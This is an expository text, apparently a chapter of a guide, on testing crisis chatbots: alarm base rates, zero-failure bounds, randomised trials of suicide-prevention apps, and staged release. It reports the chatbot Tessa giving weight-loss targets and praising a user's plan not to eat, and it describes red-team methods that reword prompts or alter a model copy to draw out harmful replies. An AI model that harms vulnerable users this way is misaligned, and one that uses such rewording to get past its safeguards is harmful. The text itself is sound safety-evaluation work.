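Crises are more common in some services than others. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), by current and former employees of the peer-support company Supportiv, found suicidal thoughts in 3.19% of its live group chats. On a general-purpose chatbot, where most people want help with emails or homework, the share is likely to be far lower. If the judge catches every crisis, 100,000 conversations produce these alarms:

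| Share of conversations that are crises | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.19% | 3,190 | 774 | 80% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 792 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 799 | 11% |

The detector is the same in every row. A company that buys a detector that performed well in a mental-health app and installs it in a general-purpose chatbot should expect most of its alarms to be false. The last row is also uncertain, because the 99.2% specificity was estimated from only five false alarms. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 98.1% to 99.7%, so between 5% and 25% of the alarms would be correct.

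Even a test with no recorded failures doesn't remove the problem. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct, but if it gives one for every 13,000 people without the condition, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

If every alarm sent the police or contacted a relative, a crisis rate of 0.1% would mean eight needless interventions for every correct alert. Automatic transfers to responders would also take up their time. Suppose a responder needs 20 minutes for a real crisis and five to recognize a false alarm. With 100 real crises and 799 false alarms, responders would spend two-thirds of their time on people who didn't need them, while others waited.

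Stamatis and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem. In September, they sent clinicians every session that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings and the classifier had not flagged. Of the 276 sessions the clinicians read, 231 were not crises, and the clinicians couldn't keep up that volume. For December, the researchers required three flags out of four, which cut the number to 68, about half of which were real crises. All three failures from September had at least three flags, so the stricter rule would have caught them.

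When Supportiv's software flags a message, a trained moderator asks the user directly whether they want to kill themselves right now. Users who say yes, or can't confirm that they are safe, get a page of crisis services they can reach with one click. In 2024, moderators made 5,472 such referrals, about 15 a day, from about 450,000 visits. A chatbot could ask the same question before it alerts anyone, but a frightened user might falsely say no.

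### What breaks the bound

The formula assumes that conversations are independent. Running one simulated patient many times breaks this assumption, because a chatbot that misreads the patient once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, if the chatbot either always or never fails a given patient, 160 crisis conversations with 80 patients count as only 80, and the bound doubles from 1.85% to 3.7%. Conversations with real users aren't independent either, because the same person may come back every night. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* avoids a similar problem by treating an input with about 43,700 events as a single trial, which fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A developer can likewise count each user, rather than each conversation, as one trial.

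The bound also applies only to the version that the developer tested. A fix for one failure may cause another, so the old version's clean results don't apply to the new one. A short retest also can't confirm that a rare failure has become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a change that halves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The old version would get through 520 trials without a failure 59% of the time, and the improved one 77% of the time, so a clean result barely distinguishes them. If the original rate is 1 in 100, the improved version is ten times as likely as the old one to get through 458 trials without a failure.

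Coded or vague language can keep a crisis out of the count. One Ash user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the crisis, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. A reviewer who saw only the later messages might have concluded there was no crisis. If the model had missed it too, the session would have been left out of both the failures and the total number of crises used to calculate the failure rate.

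Vague language can have the same effect without any code. In *Evaluating LLMs for Suicide Risk Detection*, Keskin gave an older Gemini model 60 short statements that a clinician had classified. When someone had been wondering about death, but not how or when it would happen, the model replied with a long account of the biology and cultural meaning of dying. Keskin could count this as a failure only because the clinician had already classified the statement.

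Errors by the automated judge weaken the bound in a way that a developer can calculate. If the judge recognises a share s of the real failures, then a test in which it finds none gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

In the validation of VERA-MH, the least sensitive judge flagged 77% of the behaviour that clinicians considered highly harmful. With that judge, 30,000 conversations with no detected failures would put the upper limit at about 1 in 7,700 instead of 1 in 10,000. But this correction assumes the judge misses failures at random. If it misses the same hints as the chatbot, the real failure rate could be much higher.

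Finally, some outcomes never enter the data. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone told that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The Ash audit checked whether crisis resources appeared in the session, so it can't show whether anyone used them or what happened to users afterwards. It covered only users who had agreed to share their data. It also excluded sessions with fewer than three messages, so it would have missed what may be one of the worst failures a crisis chatbot can have, in which a person discloses suicidal thoughts, reads one reply and never writes back.

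### From a rate to a number of people

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds tiny until it is applied to a very large service. Take the estimate of 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Assume that each has one crisis conversation a week and that the system fails in 1 of every 10,000, a hypothetical rate:

1,350,000 ÷ 10,000 = 135 failures a week

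Each week, 135 people would tell the system that they were in danger and not receive the required response, or about 7,000 a year. A failure would not necessarily lead to a death, because many of these people would have other help or would get through the night without any.

If the 1 in 10,000 is an upper bound from a clean test, 135 failures a week is the most the test reasonably allows, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that upper bounds can backfire when used in further calculations, and that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers. For instance, after 30,000 clean conversations, starting from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely gives an estimate of about 45 failures a week, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral assumption, gives about 22. The article recommends using all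 the available information, which for a chatbot would include how often earlier versions failed.

### Failure rates too low to test

A company with that many users might want a failure rate of 1 in 10 million crisis conversations, which would mean about seven failures a year. To support a claim of that rate by testing, it would need about 30 million crisis conversations without a failure. Even if somebody correctly checked every crisis conversation on ChatGPT, collecting 30 million would take 22 weeks, and the company would probably have changed the model by then.

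Engineers met this problem long ago with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for programs that run on demand, since showing a limit of one failure in a billion runs requires about three billion runs without a failure.

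Layered safeguards would get around this only if the layers failed independently, but chatbot layers can miss the same hints. Butler and Finelli add that one can't simply assume independence, and that confirming it takes as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. They cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

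In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise argues that we can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) replies that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

The two positions are compatible, and a crisis chatbot falls between them. A small developer can test for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and a large company can test for 1 in 10,000 if it has enough crisis conversations and clinicians. To show a lower rate, a developer needs evidence other than a test with no failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proves that a program is correct on most of its inputs and tests only the remainder. Nobody can prove that about a language model's replies, but a developer can check every number in a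 helpline directory and prove that the banner always appears when the classifier raises an alarm.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test with no failures still contains some information about how close the system came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that a small test never produced. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested their method on Claude models. It has four steps:

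1. Collect several hundred messages of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate how likely each message is to draw the harmful reply, either by sending it many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.
3. Take the ten messages with the highest probabilities and measure how quickly the probability rises towards the top of the list.
4. Extend that trend to the number of messages expected after release.

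The trend has a particular form. If p is the probability for the worst message out of n, then −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst message in 100 draws a harmful reply once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Another fall of a third gives 2.67, and one more gives 1.78:

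worst of 10,000 messages: 10^(−2.67) ≈ 1 in 460

worst of 100,000 messages: 10^(−1.78) ≈ 1 in 60

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 messages once would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet the forecast is that some user will eventually write a message on which the chatbot fails once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 messages. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. They extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, and they assumed that people would send the same kinds of messages after release as in the test. That assumption would be false if a crisis chatbot started with adults and later reached teenagers.

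Estimating the probability for each message takes the most computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this computation. The method alters a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies much more often, samples replies from the copy, and weights each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

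They also found that small changes in wording can greatly affect the risk. They reworded a request for ways to demean someone 25 times, without trying to trick the model. With the wording most likely to produce a harmful reply, the estimated chance of one from a small Llama model rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A developer who tests only one wording of each suicidal disclosure may therefore learn little about how the chatbot responds to other wordings.

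Neither team tested its method on crisis conversations. Angell and colleagues tried theirs only on single messages, and it needs access to the model's inner workings, which a developer who rents a model from another company won't have. Both methods also require a precise definition of the harmful reply, which is easier to write for an explicit endorsement of suicide than for a warm reply that leaves out the next step. Such omissions are common enough to count directly, so a developer can reserve the forecasts for rare harmful replies and use them to decide which messages clinicians should examine before release.

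## Find out whether talking to it helps

A chatbot can give good replies, keep giving them in long conversations and hardly ever fail, yet leave people at no lower risk of suicide. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare people who were offered it with similar people who weren't. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist at the US health system Kaiser Permanente, and his colleagues did this for an online programme based on a proven therapy. People offered the programme harmed themselves more often than people who got only their usual care.

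### A proven therapy, shortened and put online

The trial, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), took place in four US health systems whose patients routinely fill in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. A computer program picked out adults who reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the previous 14 days and randomly assigned 18,882 of them to three groups. The first group continued with usual care, with no contact from the researchers. In the second, called care management, clinicians sent regular messages to check each person's risk and encourage follow-up appointments.

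The third group received an invitation to a website that taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment that reduces repeated self-harm in people who volunteer for it. The skills included paced breathing and observing a painful emotion without judging it. Coaches, who were trained clinicians, sent messages encouraging people to practise, and people who had been suicidal themselves helped design the messages (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*). Ursula Whiteside, who later read Sophie Rottenberg's log, was on the study team. A reviewer who scored the messages one by one would probably have approved of them.

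The researchers then searched health records and death records for self-harm over the next 18 months:

| Group | People analysed | People who harmed themselves | Risk over 18 months | Risk relative to usual care (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | 3.10% | |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 3.27% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 3.92% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

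The percentages allow for people who left their health plan early. The abstract gives 3.27% for usual care as well, but the 3.10% in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) fits the number of events. Of the 540 people who harmed themselves, 45 died.

For every 1,000 people offered skills training, about eight more harmed themselves than under usual care, and the confidence interval only just excludes no difference. The skills group also did worse under a narrower definition, which counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, and under a broader one, but those differences could be due to chance. The programme probably did some harm, but how much is uncertain.

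### Why it may have done harm

Simon and his colleagues suggested that some patients found the limited help unsatisfying and became more discouraged, according to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. About 39% of those offered the website ever used it or contacted the coach, 12% were still doing so after three months, and 2% after nine. NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that risk was highest among people who started either programme and stopped within three months, and lowest among those who declined at the outset.

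This pattern is consistent with discouragement but doesn't prove it. People who try a programme and give up may have been worse off from the start, and the trial's protocol included a warning that comparing people by how much they took part would be biased.

Simon also pointed out that the coaches couldn't immediately tell how their messages came across, and said a team shouldn't keep contacting someone who finds the contact unhelpful. The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental health research, questions the choice of four skills from a much larger therapy, comparing this to taking a few questions out of a questionnaire and expecting them to work alone. In an editorial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested that the problem may have been how the programmes were delivered, not the therapies behind them.

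Displacement is a less likely explanation, at least for professional care, because all three groups used other mental health services about equally. The trial couldn't measure whether people confided less in friends. People with a coach may also have been more likely to seek care or admit to self-harm, which would have put more cases on record. The researchers ran the two extra analyses partly to check for this, but the results were inconclusive.

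Like the skills website, a crisis chatbot is cheap, brief and easy to abandon, and its developers may have borrowed exercises from a therapy that worked in person. But people choose to use a chatbot, whereas the trial offered help to patients who hadn't asked for it. Everyone in the trial also had access to specialist care, and SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that results might differ for people without it. Developers therefore can't use the trial to predict what a chatbot will do, but it does show that they can't assume low-intensity help is harmless because its exercises come from a therapy that worked in person.

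### Choose what to compare it with

A trial of BrighterSide, a self-guided app for people with suicidal thoughts, shows why a comparison group is needed. The trial, reported in *Efficacy of BrighterSide, a Self-Guided App for Suicidal Ideation* (Josifovski, Torok and colleagues, 2024), recruited 550 Australian adults who had been suicidal in the previous two weeks. Half got the app, which offered five-minute exercises, a safety plan and a daily check-in. The other half got details of crisis services and waited 12 weeks for the app.

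Participants rated their suicidal thoughts from 0 to 50, where 21 or more indicates high risk. Both groups started at about 26 and improved by similar amounts. If the researchers had given everyone the app, they would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the app. As with callers to crisis lines, people can improve on their own, and that improvement can be mistaken for a benefit of the app.

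Low use may explain why the app had no effect, since only 36% of the app group tried even one activity in the first module. Dropout also makes the result less certain. Among people whose suicidal thoughts were less severe at the start, 80% of the app group had stopped answering surveys by week 12, compared with 59% of the waiting group.

Another weakness of a waiting list is that people know whether they got the app. Those who did may feel better because they expect to, and those who didn't may be disappointed. Torok, McGillivray and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, avoided this problem with a sham app. They enrolled 692 people aged 17 to 24. Two-thirds got LifeBuoy, an app that teaches ways of coping with intense emotion and distress. The rest got an app that looked the same and had the same safety plan and mood tracker,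 but gave only general advice about wellbeing. Participants didn't know which one they had.

Average suicidal ideation, on the same 50-point scale, changed as follows:

| Group | Start | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeBuoy | 26.2 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Sham app | 26.7 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 20.0 |

The sham group improved by almost seven points, so most of LifeBuoy's ten-point improvement might have happened without its exercises. The difference between the groups is still good evidence that the exercises helped, but Torok and colleagues warn that this difference is probably an overestimate, because 43% of participants didn't complete the last survey.

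Josifovski and colleagues suggest that LifeBuoy did better because it follows a more consistent therapy and unlocks its modules in order, while BrighterSide mixed several therapies and let users pick. LifeBuoy's users were also younger and used their app more, so nobody can be sure which difference mattered. A developer can't rely on a trial of somebody else's product, since even the same programme can give different results elsewhere. A Dutch online course slightly reduced suicidal thoughts, but its English adaptation had no detectable effect in Australia.

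For a crisis chatbot, the right comparator depends on the decision that the trial is meant to inform:

| Compared with | What the trial can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a waiting list | Whether offering the chatbot is better than offering no new help | Hope and disappointment can affect how people rate themselves |
| A crisis line number | Whether the conversation adds anything to a referral | The result depends on how many people ring and how quickly someone answers |
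| A sham chatbot | Whether the chatbot's particular method works | A friendly sham may help or harm people too |
| A general-purpose chatbot | Whether a purpose-built system is better than what people already use | The other company may change its model during the trial |
| A trained human | What people lose or gain if software replaces a responder | The trial needs many staff |

### Choose the outcome and when to measure it

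Researchers have to name their main outcome before they see any results. If a chatbot has no effect and they test 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A trial's result can also depend on when the last survey is done. LifeBuoy was no better than the sham at 30 days but clearly better at 60, so a one-month trial would have missed the benefit. BrighterSide's users were less distressed than the waiting group at six weeks but not at 12, so a shorter trial would have made it look more useful than it was. A trial of a crisis chatbot needs to measure its effects within hours, because the most dangerous phase can be that short, and again over many months, because dependence and displacement take time to develop.

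Distress is easy to measure, but people can feel less distressed and remain suicidal, as BrighterSide's users did at six weeks. Suicidal ideation is closer to what matters, but LifeBuoy reduced ideation without any detectable effect on suicide attempts. At 120 days, 5.1% of each group reported an attempt in the previous month. Fewer LifeBuoy users reported self-harm or an attempt that needed medical care at 30 and 60 days, but the numbers were very small (6 against 8 at each survey, in groups of different sizes) and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis. Talk It Over measured only the change in mood over a single conversation, which is even weaker evidence.

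If a chatbot is meant to connect people with human help, a good outcome to measure is whether they use that help. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested an automatic prompt on Koko, a mental health app. When a classifier detected a crisis in a post, the app showed users in the treatment group a short message correcting common misconceptions about crisis services. The prompt was associated with a 23% increase in use of those services.

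This study seems to be the closest anyone has come to comparing a bare referral with a supportive one, but it tested a short scripted prompt, not a chatbot's conversation. It also relied on people's own reports of whether they had used a service, and one of the three researchers worked for Koko. A company could get firmer evidence by asking a crisis line to count the contacts from each version of a button.

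Such prompts have plenty of room to help. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. Although 70% score high, fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Contact is only a step towards safety, so a trial should also measure whether anyone answered and whether the person was safer afterwards.

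### Work out how many people the trial needs

Suicide attempts are rare enough that even a useful chatbot needs a very large trial. Suppose that 4% of the comparison group will attempt suicide during the trial, and that the chatbot would lower this to 3.2%, a fall of one-fifth. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

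n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 from the 80% power. In this case

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0310) ÷ 0.008² ≈ 8,500

or 17,000 people altogether. If 40% of them never answer the final survey, the researchers have to recruit more than 28,000, and the answers may still be biased. Using health records, as Simon's team did, avoids most of that loss.

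The same formula gives very different numbers for other outcomes:

| Outcome | Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation score | A difference of 0.3 standard deviations | About 175 |
| Use of a crisis service | A rise from 10% to 12.3% | About 2,900 |
| Suicide attempts | A fall from 4% to 3.2% | About 8,500 |
| Suicide deaths | A fall from 0.24% to 0.19% | About 147,000 |

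The first row uses the version of the formula for averages. The starting rate in the last row is the share of people in Simon's trial who died by suicide. Almost no trial could be large enough to detect a fall in deaths. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* (Shi, Sutori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 articles and found only one study that had measured suicide deaths, and no one in it died by suicide.

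Even Simon's trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. It aimed for 6,500 people per group, but the simple formula gives about 8,800 for the effect and power its researchers wanted. In the editorial, quoted by the psychiatrist Gratzer, Stanley and Dixon also considered the trial underpowered, because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. The results for care management are compatible with anything from a 16% fall in risk to a 37% rise, so they don't show that it has no effect.

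Low use makes a benefit much harder to detect. If only 39% of people use the chatbot they are offered, and it prevents one-fifth of suicide attempts among them, the attempt rate for the whole group falls only from 4% to about 3.7%. Detecting that would take roughly 60,000 people per group. Comparing only the people who used the chatbot would not solve the problem, because they chose to use it and may differ from those who didn't.

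A chatbot company could do better by randomising people when a crisis conversation begins, so that nearly everyone receives the version they were assigned. The Koko trial came close to this by including people only after a post had signalled a crisis. A large company could reach 17,000 people quickly, but learning what happened to them would be harder, because that requires their consent and a partner with access to health records.

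### Watch for harm while the trial is running

In most treatment trials, a doctor reviews each suicide attempt to judge whether the treatment caused it. This doesn't work in a large trial of suicidal people, because researchers expect hundreds of attempts regardless of treatment. Simon and colleagues instead planned to compare the rates of suicide attempts in each group three times a year and report them to an independent safety board. They looked only for harm, because most people would have joined the trial before the researchers could be confident of a benefit.

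Simon and Shortreed (2021) describe a flaw in the plan in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*. An ethics board had ruled that the interim checks could not include outcomes for people who actively refused a programme. Those people turned out to have the lowest risk. Leaving them out made both programmes look more dangerous than usual care, where nobody was offered a programme and so nobody was excluded for refusing one.

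At the last check, in 2019, the analyst found a signal of increased risk. When the programmers added the missing participants, the signal fell below the threshold, and the board recommended that the trial continue. The final analysis, which included everyone, found more self-harm in the skills group. Simon and Shortreed concluded that interim checks must include everyone randomised, and that the study team needs to be able to talk to the safety board.

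A trial of a crisis chatbot should set its threshold for stopping beforehand, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely and an enthusiastic team can always find a reason to continue. Pausing for harm should require less evidence than declaring a benefit. The board monitoring the trial also needs recent data. Simon's team warned that records of a suicide attempt could take three months or more to arrive, so the trial should also collect quicker reports from users and staff.

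Participants also need help during the trial, whichever group they are in. In the LifeBuoy trial, anyone who reported an adverse event got a message asking whether they wanted a psychologist to contact them. Nobody said yes, although 42 people reported going to hospital after self-harm or a suicide attempt. Researchers should therefore phone people who report an attempt rather than wait for them to ask for help. They should also ask, as BrighterSide's team did, whether the person thinks the product contributed.

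### When it is fair to withhold the chatbot

The ethics boards for Simon's trial were concerned about leaving suicidal people in a comparison group without a tool that might help them. The researchers answered that people in usual care would get the same care as if there had been no trial. The boards also asked whether the programmes themselves might raise the risk. The researchers replied that both drew on effective treatments and that taking part was voluntary. The trial went ahead as a trial of minimal-risk programmes in a high-risk population. People in usual care did at least as well as those offered either programme.

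A trial can fairly withhold the chatbot from some participants as long as nobody knows whether it does more good than harm. Everyone in the trial should still get whatever is already known to help, including a working crisis line number and a quick response if they report an attempt. If a human responder is available, the trial shouldn't give someone a chatbot instead unless there is good evidence that the chatbot is about as safe.

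Consent is a harder problem. Simon's team randomised people without asking them first, because a trial limited to people who agreed to outreach could not have shown how outreach affects everyone else. The people in usual care never knew about the study. The team got permission only after long discussions with ethics boards and federal officials. Technology companies often compare two versions of a product without telling users, but when those users are suicidal, they should put the comparison through the same kind of independent review.

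### What trials of chatbots have found so far

As of December 2026, no published randomised trial seems to have tested a language-model chatbot in people recruited because they were suicidal, and the existing trials address easier questions.

The best-known trial is Therabot's, from 2025. According to Refractor's *Landmark mental health study puts chatbots to the test*, researchers gave the chatbot to 106 people with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or an eating disorder for four weeks, while a control group waited. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. These figures compare the same people before and after, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. The trial selected people by diagnosis, not for being in a suicidal crisis, so the fall in symptoms can't show whether Therabot prevents suicide attempts.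 A company that copied the software without the staff who check its replies couldn't expect the same results.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no intervention. The three-week trial had 147 adults and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Both chatbots lowered scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, by a similar, modest amount compared with no intervention, but neither significantly affected anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. The purpose-built chatbot was no better than ChatGPT on any measure, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Many people in distress already have a general-purpose chatbot on their phone, so a company that sells a specialised one should have to show that it does better.

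In *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot by instructing GPT-4 to calm a suicidal person, build trust, find the source of the crisis, look for solutions and finally obtain a commitment not to self-harm for the time being. Twenty psychology professionals then played suicidal users and completed a questionnaire, rating the chatbot's emotional support at nearly 6 out of 7 and their overall satisfaction at 6.

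No suicidal person took part in the study. Cui and colleagues explain that testing an unproven system on people at risk could harm them, and they plan small supervised trials next. Starting with professionals is sensible, but their ratings can't support the paper's claim that the chatbot provides effective treatment to people with suicidal ideation. A professional who is acting can judge whether the chatbot asked for a commitment tactfully, but researchers would have to study people at risk to find out whether they keep it.

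Reports of "text-based" or "chat-based" help also need careful reading, because the help may not come from a chatbot. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) announced a trial in which 51 teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts made a crisis plan by chat, made one in person, or completed a safety plan online alone. Two weeks later, nearly 40% no longer reported suicidal thoughts, whichever format they had used. It's unclear from the announcement whether a clinician or a program wrote the chat messages, so the study shouldn't count as evidence for chatbots. The trial had about 17 teenagers per group and no untreated group, so the equal results could mean that all three formats work or that many of the teenagers would have improved anyway.

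### What users' own accounts can show

Some people believe a chatbot saved their life. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used the companion app Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

These accounts are worth taking seriously because people know things about their own crises that no outcome measure records, such as what they were about to do and which words made them stop. Thirty accounts are a good reason to run a trial, and researchers can use them to decide what to test.

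The survey responses can't show how often Replika helps, or whether it helps more people than it harms. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and someone who was talking to Replika when they passed may credit the app. The survey also left out anyone who had given up on the app within a month, and it couldn't include users who had died.

Users can also like a product that doesn't work. In the BrighterSide trial, the app reduced suicidal thoughts no more than waiting did, but 85% of those who answered a survey about it found it easy to use. The six people who agreed to an interview at the end were mostly positive. They found the distraction and mindfulness exercises useful, and said that the check-in made them feel less of a burden on others.

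These interviews were with people who had stayed for 12 weeks. Developers should try just as hard to reach people who used the chatbot briefly and left, since people like them had the highest risk in Simon's trial.

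## Release in stages, monitor, and decide in advance when to stop

A chatbot can do well in a trial and still harm people after release, because the version that reaches the public may not be the one that researchers tested. This happened in 2023 with Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders. Tessa wasn't designed for suicidal users, but the developer of a crisis chatbot could easily make the same mistakes.

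### Tessa

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had run a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to Wells in *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders*. Five or six paid staff and a changing group of 90 to 165 volunteers answered them. Contacts more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of the people getting in touch were in crisis. One volunteer described a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days.

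In late March 2023 the staff told NEDA they had formed a union. Days later, NEDA told them on a recorded call that they would lose their jobs, and the board chair said there would be "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the decision. Managers blamed waiting times and, in an email to volunteers, the legal risk of crisis-level calls, which had pushed up insurance premiums. NEDA later told the news site Context that the chatbot was never meant to replace the helpline (*The (AI) therapist is in*), which is hard to reconcile with the recording.

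A team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, designed Tessa as a rule-based chatbot that took users through a course on body image over several weeks. In a small study, college students who used it had larger reductions in their concerns about weight and shape than a control group, three and six months later. Fitzsimmons-Craft said a program with a limited set of replies couldn't "go off the rails". But her team had also found that Tessa sometimes reinforced harmful behaviour. When it asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user answered that they would not eat, and Tessa congratulated them. As with ELIZA's templates, the designers could check every reply in advance but couldn't know which user message it would follow.

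In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

Two warnings followed. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders organisation sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass quickly removed the wording and said it came from Tessa's script, not the AI feature, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. Early in 2023 the AI feature gave an answer that broke NEDA's guidelines, and Cass corrected that too.

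In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Within a few messages, it was giving her weight-loss targets. NEDA, which had already closed its helpline, disabled Tessa indefinitely within days, on 30 May.

A short set of test conversations, run when Cass added the new feature, would probably have caught the problem first, because Maxwell needed only an ordinary question and a few follow-ups to find it. NEDA could have run that test only if it had known about the change, so an organisation that buys a chatbot needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of every update and lets the buyer refuse it. The October wording shows why retesting has to follow every change, including edits to scripts, instructions and filters as well as new models.

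A written threshold for suspending Tessa would have given NEDA a second chance to find the problem. Each warning led to one corrected answer, and nobody seems to have asked how a reply that no eating disorder expert would have written got into the product. If NEDA had decided beforehand to suspend Tessa after one reply promoting dieting until somebody found the source, the investigation in October might have uncovered the upgrade seven months before Maxwell's test.

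### Widen the release in steps

A developer can limit the harm from an undetected failure by starting with few users and plenty of human cover. The numbers in this plan are illustrative:

| Stage | Users | Human cover | What clinicians read | Condition for widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 adults who already have a clinician | A responder is on duty whenever the chatbot is open | Every conversation | No harmful replies, and a responder answers every alert within two minutes |
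| 2 | 2,000 adults | A responder is on duty at all hours | Every flagged conversation and a tenth of the rest | 299 crisis conversations without a false negative, which keeps the upper limit at 1% |
| 3 | Any adult | A crisis line has agreed to take the expected number of handoffs | Every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest | None, but the withdrawal thresholds still apply |

The first group will be safer than later users because they have a clinician, so their results can't show how the chatbot affects people who have told nobody that they are suicidal. The second stage therefore has to include such people. Teenagers need a separate staged release.

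A company can promise human backup without having enough staff to provide it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that, at a November 2025 meeting on chatbots that treat mental illness, one participant asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human-in-the-loop" requirement with too few people. Chase Chick, whose company's app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation raises concern, replied that the rules must require enough licensed staff for the number of users. A developer can set a maximum waiting time for reaching these staff and admit no new users while waits exceed it.

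The committee also advised developers to collect the same kinds of evidence after release as before it, and to follow trends (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). Clinicians who review live conversations should therefore use the same criteria they used for simulated patients. If the chatbot asked directly about suicide in 90% of simulated crises but does so in only 60% of real ones, either the simulated patients were too easy or the released product differs from the version tested.

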